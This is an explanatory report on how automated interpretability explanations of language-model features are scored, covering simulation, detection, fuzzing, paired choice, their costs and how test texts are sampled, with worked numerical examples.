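# Evaluation metrics for automated interpretability of neural network features

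## What is being scored: features, explanations and predicted activations

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, receives texts that activate some part of the network and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of diseases". Another model, the scorer, receives only that explanation and some new text, and predicts where the part will be active. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the explanation scores. OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, and researchers have since applied it to other kinds of parts and to much larger models.

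### Features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into long lists of numbers. A *feature* is any internal quantity that gives one number per token or per input, and that number is the feature's *activation*. The simplest feature is a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function of the input that returns a single number as a feature, including a weighted sum of many neurons (a "direction" in the network's internal space). Papers also use the terms "unit", "latent" and "dimension" for features, often without distinguishing them.

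Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in a sentence. The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of many. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction is

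$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the non-negative activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is that feature's direction. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total activation, and the second penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions were approximate, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the model's state.

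Neurons are still in use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

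One example on Neuronpedia is a feature from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It belongs to an SAE with 16,384 features, of which about 130 are active on an average token. Neuronpedia lists the feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero, as 0.233%, or roughly one token in 430. Three explainers have described it. GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to various diseases and medical conditions", and GPT-5 wrote something similar. Claude 4.5 Sonnet described it more narrowly, as responding to the word "disease" itself in medical and scientific contexts. All three explanations sound plausible, but Claude's implies different activations from the other two on a sentence that mentions malaria without using the word "disease".

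Two explainers can describe the same feature very differently. For a feature in Gemma-2-27B, one wrote "Lyme disease, Freud, Fourier Transform, dA" and another wrote that it responds to diseases, medical conditions and people who have them. Neuronpedia shows no score for either explanation, so a visitor has no measured basis for choosing between them.

### From activating texts to predictions

A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated explanations fail. That is too many for anyone to settle such questions by reading, so researchers use automated pipelines. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used one.

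Paulo and colleagues first run the network over 10 million tokens of web text and record every feature's activations. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens and list their activation strengths. The explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, receives these excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common. The scorer then receives the description with other excerpts, some activating and some not, and must identify which ones activate the feature. The recorded activations supply the right answers, so no human needs to label the excerpts. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations at about $200 per million features.

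Explanations must be scored on texts the explainer has not seen, because an explainer shown forty texts can write a sentence that fits those forty and little else. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore require that the texts used for explaining and scoring do not overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two separate sets of articles for the same reason, each with about 500,000 tokens. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

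### The statistical terms

The table below shows the last step for one ten-token sentence, using invented numbers. The first row holds the real activations of a disease feature, and the other rows hold what a scorer might predict from three explanations.

| | The | clinic | treats | heart | disease | and | , | rarely | , | malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
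| Predicted from "the word *disease*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "names of diseases" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "medical language" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The *minimum* of the real activations is 0 and the *maximum* is 10. Their *mean*, the sum divided by the count, is 20/10 = 2. Their *median*, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is 0 because seven of the ten are zero. A *quantile*, which generalises the median, is the value that a given share of the numbers do not exceed. Eight of the ten activations are 2 or less, so the 80% quantile is 2. Researchers often split a feature's non-zero activations into quartiles (four equal groups) or deciles (ten) and draw texts from each, so that they test weak activations as well as strong ones.

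The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and measures spread. It is about 3.6 in this sentence.

*Correlation* measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together. With $a$ for the real activations, $p$ for the predictions, bars for means and $\sigma$ for standard deviations, the usual (Pearson) form is

$$r = \frac{\text{mean of } (a-\bar a)(p-\bar p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

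The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect it, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its true size still gets 1. For the explanation "names of diseases", the covariance is 14 and the standard deviations are 3.58 and 4, so the correlation is 14 / (3.58 × 4) ≈ 0.98.

*Precision* and *recall* depend only on whether a token (or a whole passage) is active, not on how strongly. They treat the explanation as a classifier, which sorts text into active and inactive. Precision is the share of tokens predicted to be active that are active. Recall is the share of active tokens that the explanation correctly predicts. The explanation "medical language" picks out five tokens, three of which are active, so its precision is 3/5. Those three are the only active tokens, so its recall is 3/3.

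| Explanation | Correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word *disease* | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Names of diseases | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Medical language | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Someone who looked only at recall would choose "medical language", which has the lowest correlation of the three. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI illustrated the same two errors with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad and lowers precision, while one that mentions "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow and lowers recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

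Explanations are treated as classifiers because activations are *sparse*, meaning that nearly all of them are zero. The invented sentence is unrealistic in this respect, since three in ten of its tokens are active, while the real disease feature is active on less than 0.3% of tokens. Paulo and colleagues argue that with so many zeros, a crude predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by giving zero where it predicts the feature is inactive and the feature's average non-zero activation everywhere else.

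That argument is weaker when the non-zero values differ greatly. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large values account for much of the total or the variance. If 990 of 1,000 tokens have activation 0, nine have activation 1 and one has activation 100, the single large value makes up 92% of the total and more than 99% of the variance. A correlation computed on these tokens therefore depends almost entirely on the scorer's prediction for that one token.

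### Two averages

Scoring reduces the predictions for one feature, over all its tokens or passages, to one number, the *feature score*. It then combines the feature scores of many features into a *summary score*, which papers usually print in their tables.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), an audit of scoring data, follows the common practice for both steps. For each feature, Chen pools the tokens from all its texts and computes a single correlation between real and predicted activations. Because a correlation is built from averages, as the formula above shows, this step already averages over texts. Chen then averages the correlations over 49 features, getting 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The difference is good evidence that the scorer used the explanations, but the mean doesn't show whether most features scored near 0.33 or a few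 scored very well and the rest badly.

The two steps need not use the same arithmetic. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which compares SAE designs, gives the scorer four active and four inactive passages per feature. With $r^+$ for the share of active passages that the explanation matches and $r^-$ for the share of inactive ones that it correctly rejects, the feature score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

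An explanation that matches all four active passages and rejects two of the four inactive ones scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. One so vague that it matches everything scores 0, because it rejects none of the inactive passages. Under this formula, success on one kind of passage does not make up for failure on the other. The summary score, however, is a plain mean over 1,000 features, so a high score for one feature can offset a zero for another.

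Reducing many feature scores to a single mean or median can hide differences between features. Four features with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean and median of 0.5, as do four features that all score 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.4 for the first set and 0 for the second. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar loss in practice, using features of the small model Pythia-160M scored on four collections of text. On one common task, the mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Yet across the paper's experiments, the highest-ranked features on one collection or random draw of texts could overlap with those on another hardly more than expected by chance.

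### What people use the scores for

Whether individual feature scores or their mean matters depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing features to study by hand, trace through the network or *steer* with (raise or lower by hand to change the model's output) needs trustworthy scores for individual features, and a stable mean doesn't help. Feature scores also show which features no short description fits. Paulo and colleagues expect some features to have no simple explanation, and want the pipeline to give those a poor score instead of obscuring the problem with a fluent sentence.

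Researchers use summary scores to compare methods. To compare two explainers, they have both describe the same features. The same scores can also provide feedback for training a better explainer. To compare SAE designs, they keep the explainer and scorer fixed and change the features. Templeton and colleagues used the same approach to compare 100 randomly chosen SAE features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. With Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and predictor, they found the SAE features significantly more interpretable on average. An unusually low summary score may also indicate that an SAE is poor throughout.

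### Inputs and outputs

All these scores test an explanation of which inputs activate a feature, not of how the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues examined these separately for one feature. They established what it responds to by observing that it was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. To test whether it also influenced the model, they had to intervene. They gave the model correct code and forced the feature's activation to three times its normal maximum, and the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there.

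A feature's activations do not always predict its effect on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove a general result. Ordinary prompts put the network only into certain internal states, and an intervention can push it into a state that no prompt produced. The recorded activations contain no information about that state. Feature scores are also computed from recorded activations, so they have the same limit.

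The evidence on written explanations is consistent with this. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons by intervention and found that even the most confident ones had little or no causal effect. Conversely, a feature that is easy to describe by its effects can have an explanation that scores low. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its explanation scored only 0.6 when the scorer had to sort passages into active and inactive. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore scores the account of what activates each feature separately from the account of what it does.

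## Setting the prediction task: simulation, detection, fuzzing and paired choice

Whoever runs the test decides what the scorer must predict, which may be the feature's activation strength on every token or only a choice between two passages. This determines which faults in an explanation can lower its score, and it can change the cost of scoring by a factor of thirty or more.

### Simulation and OpenAI's 2023 study

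In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts the activation on each token. The feature score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so chance performance is about 0. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI devised the task for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

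Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer (they call the scorer a "simulator"). They ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, showed the explainer the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, because they had found that such texts worked better for this purpose than random ones. The scorer then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on evaluation texts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe this procedure in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

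The predictions were coarse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the method as dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum and sorting them into about ten equal bins. A single outlier can push all the other activations into the lowest bin, where the scorer cannot express the differences among them. This happens, for example, if one activation is 100 and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

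Correlation was itself a substitute for a more expensive measure, the *ablation score*. To compute it, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the scorer's predictions, and measured how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities moved. They then repeated the run with the neuron fixed at its mean activation. The score compares the two disturbances:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

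Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal next-token probabilities on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's activations, $s(x)$ is the scorer's predictions and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens of the text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. Perfect predictions leave the output unchanged and score 1. Predictions score 0 if they change the output as much as replacing the activations with the mean does, and below 0 if they change it more. If the average divergence is 0.002 with the predictions and 0.010 with the mean, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

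Unlike correlation, the ablation score reflects the neuron's effect on the model's output, but calculating it requires extra runs of the network with altered activations. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable stand-in and used it for most of the study. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that helped it predict activations but meant nothing to a human reader.

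OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covered most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, so it may not cover weaker activations. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models.

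Bills and colleagues tried to determine whether the method or the neurons caused the low scores by searching for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the predictions more closely, then repeated the cycle several times. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Both figures come from a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, which the next section discusses. The method can therefore give high scores to features that suit it, but the comparison favours the directions because the search optimised the same correlation used to score them.

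Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainer models also scored higher, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than explanations written by people.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts per feature, mostly ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues objected that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE feature. A test with hardly any inactive passages is a poor check of whether the explanation rules them out. They proposed yes-or-no tasks, which take little enough compute to run on both kinds of passage.

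In *detection*, the scorer sees the explanation and five excerpts in random order, some of which activate the feature. It returns a list of ones and zeros, such as [1,0,0,0,1], to say which excerpts do. Paulo and colleagues repeat this until the scorer has judged 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 inactive ones. (Anyone who copies their published prompt should note that it includes an instruction about mislabelled tokens, which makes sense only for fuzzing.)

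*Fuzzing* uses the same format, but some tokens in each excerpt are bracketed, and the scorer judges whether every bracketed token fits the explanation. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation concerns positions in American football, so an excerpt with "tight end" bracketed is correct and one with "about" and "men" bracketed is incorrect.

In the first version of fuzzing, from July 2024, EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each decile, marked five correctly and put random marks on the other two. The number of random marks matched the average number of correct ones, so the scorer could not spot the wrong marks by counting brackets. The name comes from software testing, where "fuzzing" means feeding a program corrupted input to find its weak points.

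Both tasks are scored by the share of answers that are right, and guessing gets half of them right if the two kinds of excerpt are equally common. Raw accuracy is misleading when the mix is uneven. EleutherAI's early detection tests had 50 activating excerpts and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that always answered "active" would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's accuracy on active excerpts and its accuracy on inactive ones. A scorer that always answers "active" gets 50% on this measure.

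Paulo and colleagues measured this floor by giving the scorer random explanations. The median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for real explanations. But the scores of random explanations varied a good deal between features. In detection, a quarter were above 0.58, so a score of 0.58 for one feature doesn't show that its explanation is good.

### What each task costs

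Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 excerpts with either Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two columns give the cost per 100,000 features.

| Task | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
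| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The two versions of simulation differ in how the researcher gets the scorer's predictions. In the all-at-once version, the researcher reads them from the probabilities the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not give access to those probabilities, so these models had to write out their predictions one token at a time. For an SAE with 262,144 features and Llama as scorer, detection would cost about $1,500 and token-by-token simulation about $49,000.

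The cost gap widens if the scorer must also perform well. Claude produced higher simulation scores than Llama from the same explanations, whereas detection and fuzzing scores hardly depended on which of the two models did the scoring. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest that it is fair to compare the simpler tasks on Llama with simulation on Claude. With the token-by-token method, the cost is $588 for the simpler tasks and $219,100 for simulation. These prices are out of date, but the token counts still show the relative effort.

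Two other methods don't need a model to write answers. In *embedding* scoring, a small model turns the explanation and the excerpts into vectors, and the method treats excerpts as likely to activate the feature if their vectors are close to the explanation's. This costs about $50 per 100,000 features. In *surprisal* scoring, a language model reads each excerpt after the explanation and again after a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should make activating excerpts easier to predict than the stock phrase does. Both scores are areas under a curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. Across 800 explanations, both correlated weakly with simulation scores, with rank correlations of 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding for quick comparisons and for separating clearly bad explanations from the rest.

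### One feature under three tasks

The invented sentence from the previous section, "The clinic treats heart disease and, rarely, malaria", can show what each task leaves out. The disease feature has an activation of 2 on "heart", 10 on "disease" and 8 on "malaria". For detection, suppose the scorer also sees an inactive sentence about a council's road budget. For fuzzing, it sees the clinic sentence twice, once with "disease" and "malaria" marked and once with "clinic" and "treats" marked. ("Heart" stays unmarked because EleutherAI's method allows a threshold below which weak activations get no mark.) For simulation, it predicts every activation in the clinic sentence. A scorer that applied each explanation literally would produce these scores:

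| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of diseases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Names of diseases, above all tropical ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Medical language | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Detection can't separate the three explanations because they all match the right sentence, and it ignores the position and strength of the activations. Fuzzing reveals the flaw in "medical language", which fits the incorrectly marked tokens as well as the correctly marked ones. Only simulation lowers the score of the second explanation, which names the right tokens but reverses their activation strengths (here the scorer predicts 2 for "disease" and 10 for "malaria").

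The fuzzing result in the table depends on an unlucky choice of which two tokens to mark. The sentence has seven inactive tokens, counting the two commas, so there are 21 possible pairs. "Medical language" fits only one of them, because "and" and "rarely" are not medical. A vague explanation will therefore usually pass when the marks are random. Real scorers can also fail in the opposite way. EleutherAI looked at individual features and found that its scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked excerpts. It suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

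Paulo and colleagues found similar disagreements among real features of Gemma-2-9B. One feature's explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about formal tone. The explanation scored 0.9 in fuzzing, because the scorer could confirm that a marked "is" was such a verb. It scored 0.43 in detection, below chance, because linking verbs occur in almost any passage, so the explanation barely helped the scorer choose between passages.

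Another feature, described as active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the marks fell either on links or on text that was not a link, which the scorer could easily tell apart. In simulation, the scorer had to predict which part of the address activated the feature, and the explanation did not specify this.

Fuzzing and simulation ranked the 800 explanations fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. Detection alone is not enough for someone who needs to know which tokens activate a feature, and Paulo and colleagues advise using more than one task where possible. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation identifies the right kind of token but not the contexts in which it activates the feature.

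None of these yes-or-no tasks tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature activates. Zhang and Wang measured how much this matters using 80 synthetic features. For each, they wrote one correct explanation and one with the middle and high activations swapped, so both name the same active texts. Binary and fuzzing-style methods scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, presumably because most comparisons were ties. Predicting strengths in bins, as in simulation, scored it higher for 67.

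### Paired choice and ranking

In *paired choice*, the scorer is given two inputs and predicts which one activates the feature more. The score is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would get 50%. The scorer needs no numerical scale and no threshold for what counts as active. The researcher can make the test harder by choosing two inputs that are alike except in how strongly they activate the feature.

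Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents an early version as preliminary work. The researchers had noticed that a "flower" feature might be active on a description of one flower but not of another, though their interpretation covered both. They listed concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections, and had a language model write two sentences for each, one involving the concept and one as similar as possible without it. The scorer, Claude 3 Haiku, then had to identify which sentence had activated a given feature.

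In a companion test, Claude saw one text and two features, and chose the feature that the text was more likely to activate. This checks whether closely related features can be told apart. In both tests Claude saw examples of texts that activate the feature but no written explanation, so the scores measure how predictable a feature is from its examples, not the quality of a description. Newer SAE designs scored better than the standard one, but Anthropic thought the tests were too coarse to rank the newer designs against each other.

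Later work applies paired choice to written explanations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) studies what leads a language model to prefer one response over another, so its data already come in pairs. A feature's activation is positive when the first response shows some quality more strongly and negative when the second does. GPT-5.1 writes an explanation from the five pairs with the largest activations in either direction. GPT-5-mini then answers "A", "B" or "neither" for each of 100 other pairs with large activations.

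Each feature counts as interpretable if the answers match the signs of the activations significantly more often than chance, after correcting for the number of features tested. Passing does not require high accuracy. With 1,000 features and a simple one-sided test on 100 pairs, 70 correct answers would be enough.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used paired choice for image models because the usual measures rely on other models to recognise what an image shows, and those models are unreliable on fine distinctions, such as between two species of bird. Many of the features were also hard to put into words. They removed features that were never active, active on too many images or active mainly on backgrounds, then randomly chose 1,000 of the rest. For each feature, they found five pairs of images that the network represents almost identically but on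 which the feature's activation differs sharply.

GPT-5.6-Terra then had to pick the image with the higher activation. With a written explanation, it was right 59.0% to 74.1% of the time, depending on the image collection and the network. Accuracy was lowest on the collections of birds and cars. Showing it the feature's strongest images instead gave slightly better results in every setting. The same model had written the explanations from such images, so some information was evidently lost when it put them into words. Adding images with low activations helped more, raising accuracy on one bird collection from 66.3% to 73.0%.

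A pair of one active and one inactive text still doesn't test whether an explanation captures degrees of activation. Zhang and Wang therefore extend the task to three texts, one each from the low, middle and high range of the feature's activations. The scorer puts them in order, and only a fully correct order counts, so a random guess has a one in six chance of success. The correct explanation scored higher on this test for all 80 synthetic features with swapped strengths.

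Paired choice and ranking share a limitation. The scorer must always put one text first, so it never has to judge whether any of the texts activates the feature. An explanation can lead to the correct choice in every comparison without indicating where the boundary lies between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't.

### What recent explainers and benchmarks use

Detection and fuzzing have become the default tasks for text. Paulo and colleagues released software for both, called Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an agent that investigates features by experiment, describe Delphi as the current standard and used it as their baseline because others in the field already trust it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026) reports balanced accuracy on both tasks.

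Other projects keep the yes-or-no answer but change the excerpts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) evaluates crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but can take input from several parts of a network at once. GPT-4o judges 25 short excerpts per feature, 10 around its strongest activations and 15 chosen at random. Average accuracy was at least 88% for both kinds. This test is fairly easy, since the strongest activations are usually the clearest and random text is simple to reject.

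*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses harder inactive examples. All ten excerpts strongly activate some feature, and the scorer must find the five that belong to the feature described. Guessing gets half of them right on average, but finds all five only once in 252 attempts. In a second task, the scorer sees the evidence about a feature and chooses its description from ten options, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A description general enough to fit several features does badly here, even if it accurately describes the correct one.

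Two explainers from 2026 do not use activating texts. Instead, researchers represent a feature as a direction and add it to the explainer's internal state, and the explainer has learned to describe such directions in words. The scoring of both explainers also departs from the standard tasks.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses its score as a training signal. An explainer model proposes six explanations for a feature, and another model writes four short texts to fit each one. An explanation's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The explainer then trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring explanations. In the final evaluation, a model writes ten sentences from the explanation, and a sentence succeeds if it reaches half of the feature's recorded maximum activation. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the sentences written from SAEExplainer's explanations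 succeeded, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 40% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This evaluation resembles the training signal, though He and colleagues used different prompts for the two. It also favours narrow explanations, because a text about one reliable trigger is enough to succeed even if the feature has others. In a related trade-off, more sentences succeeded when He and colleagues let the explainer propose more candidates per feature, but the explanations became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

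In a human check using paired choice, three people saw an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it. On average, they picked the activating text for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's. Guessing would give 25, so Neuronpedia's default explanations did not help much.

The other explainer has no activation-based score. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether each new explanation agrees with the one on Neuronpedia, after filtering out unreliable Neuronpedia explanations. In the best configuration, 52% to 81% agreed, depending on the set of features, compared with 1% to 3% for the same model without the special training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead has a judge rate the similarity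 of the two descriptions on a five-point scale, choosing the top rating if unsure between the top two.

Agreement is quick to measure because it needs no new activations, but it treats one model's description as the correct answer. Meng and colleagues say that it does not establish whether an explanation is correct. In one of their examples, Neuronpedia described a feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and SAEVerbalizer described it as "forever". The token that activated the feature most was consistently "forever", so a strict judge of agreement could have marked the more accurate description as wrong.

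*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) compares two descriptions of a neuron directly, so it needs no answer key. A judge sees a text that strongly activates the neuron and decides which description accounts for it better. The judge does this twice, with the order of the descriptions reversed the second time, and a description wins only if the judge picks it both times. Because every text activates the neuron, the comparison does not penalize a description for being much too broad. The judge's instructions also allow a description with several themes to win if only one of them fits the text.

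## Choosing the texts on which an explanation is tested

Testing on a random sample of ordinary writing measures how an explanation would do in normal use, but it rarely works for sparse features. If a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, the upper limit that Paulo and colleagues give for SAE features, a test on 100 random passages has a 1% chance of including an active one. In the other 99% of tests, every real activation is zero, so the correlation is undefined and an explanation that matches nothing gets every passage right.

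Collecting 50 active passages by random sampling would take about 500,000 passages. Running the network over that much text is fairly cheap, but the scorer would have to process all of it too. At the Llama prices in the previous section, detection would cost about $29 per feature instead of 0.6 cents.

The choice of text collection determines which features researchers can test, because some features rarely or never activate even in large collections. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B never activated in 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token stretches. About another 15% activated between 1 and 200 times. With 1,024-token stretches, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated.

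### A feature for "stop"

Researchers work around the shortage by choosing texts deliberately, and the "stop" feature from the first section shows what can go wrong. The example is based on a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found during Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" scored well. This report uses EleutherAI's version, in which the word before "stop" is "don't" or "won't".

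Suppose that "stop" occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the feature is active in a tenth of those. Suppose that 60% of the activating passages, including all the strongest, contain "don't stop", and the other 40% contain "won't stop". The table shows detection scores from a scorer that applies each explanation literally. The first column gives the share of correct answers and the others give balanced accuracy. The near misses are inactive passages that contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop".

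| Explanation | Strongest only | Strongest and random | All strengths and random | All strengths and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct explanation scores higher than both wrong ones only in the last column. The scores in the two middle columns are for tests in which no random passage contains "stop", which is the case in about 96% of tests with fifty random inactive passages. In those tests the first explanation gets a perfect score, although nine in ten of the passages it matches do not activate the feature.

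### Strongest activations only

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. A few dozen inputs are enough, because each contains an activation to explain. But Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall. It includes no inactive inputs, so it doesn't penalize explanations for being too broad, and the explanation "any text at all" would get a perfect score.

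Testing an explanation only on a feature's strongest examples misses some explanations that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the strongest examples with explanations written from examples of all strengths. The first kind were more concise and better at rejecting text that doesn't activate the feature, but their accuracy fell faster on weaker activations. A test on only the strongest examples would not have shown this drop, and the explainer often writes from the same range of activations.

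### Top-and-random sampling

Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on some of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and some random ones. The top texts guarantee that there are activations to predict, and the random ones are meant to expose explanations that are too broad. This method, called *top-and-random sampling*, became the standard for simulation. Paulo and colleagues say that it reduces variance with little computation but also introduces bias.

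Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) measured how well the random half of the test inputs exposes over-general explanations. They took concepts known to fit each neuron and doubled the number of inputs each concept matched, choosing the extra matches at random. A useful score should fall after this change. With uniform sampling, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, averaged over eight settings in vision and language. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60%.

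A small random sample usually misses the errors of an over-general explanation when the concept is rare. If the right concept occurs in 0.2% of inputs, the over-general version wrongly matches about another 0.2%. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these wrong matches is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or 5%. In the other 95% of tests, the two versions make identical predictions on every input and must get the same score. A 95% chance of catching the error would take about 1,500 random inputs. Many of the neurons in the study presumably respond to more common concepts, because otherwise the score would have fallen less often than it did.

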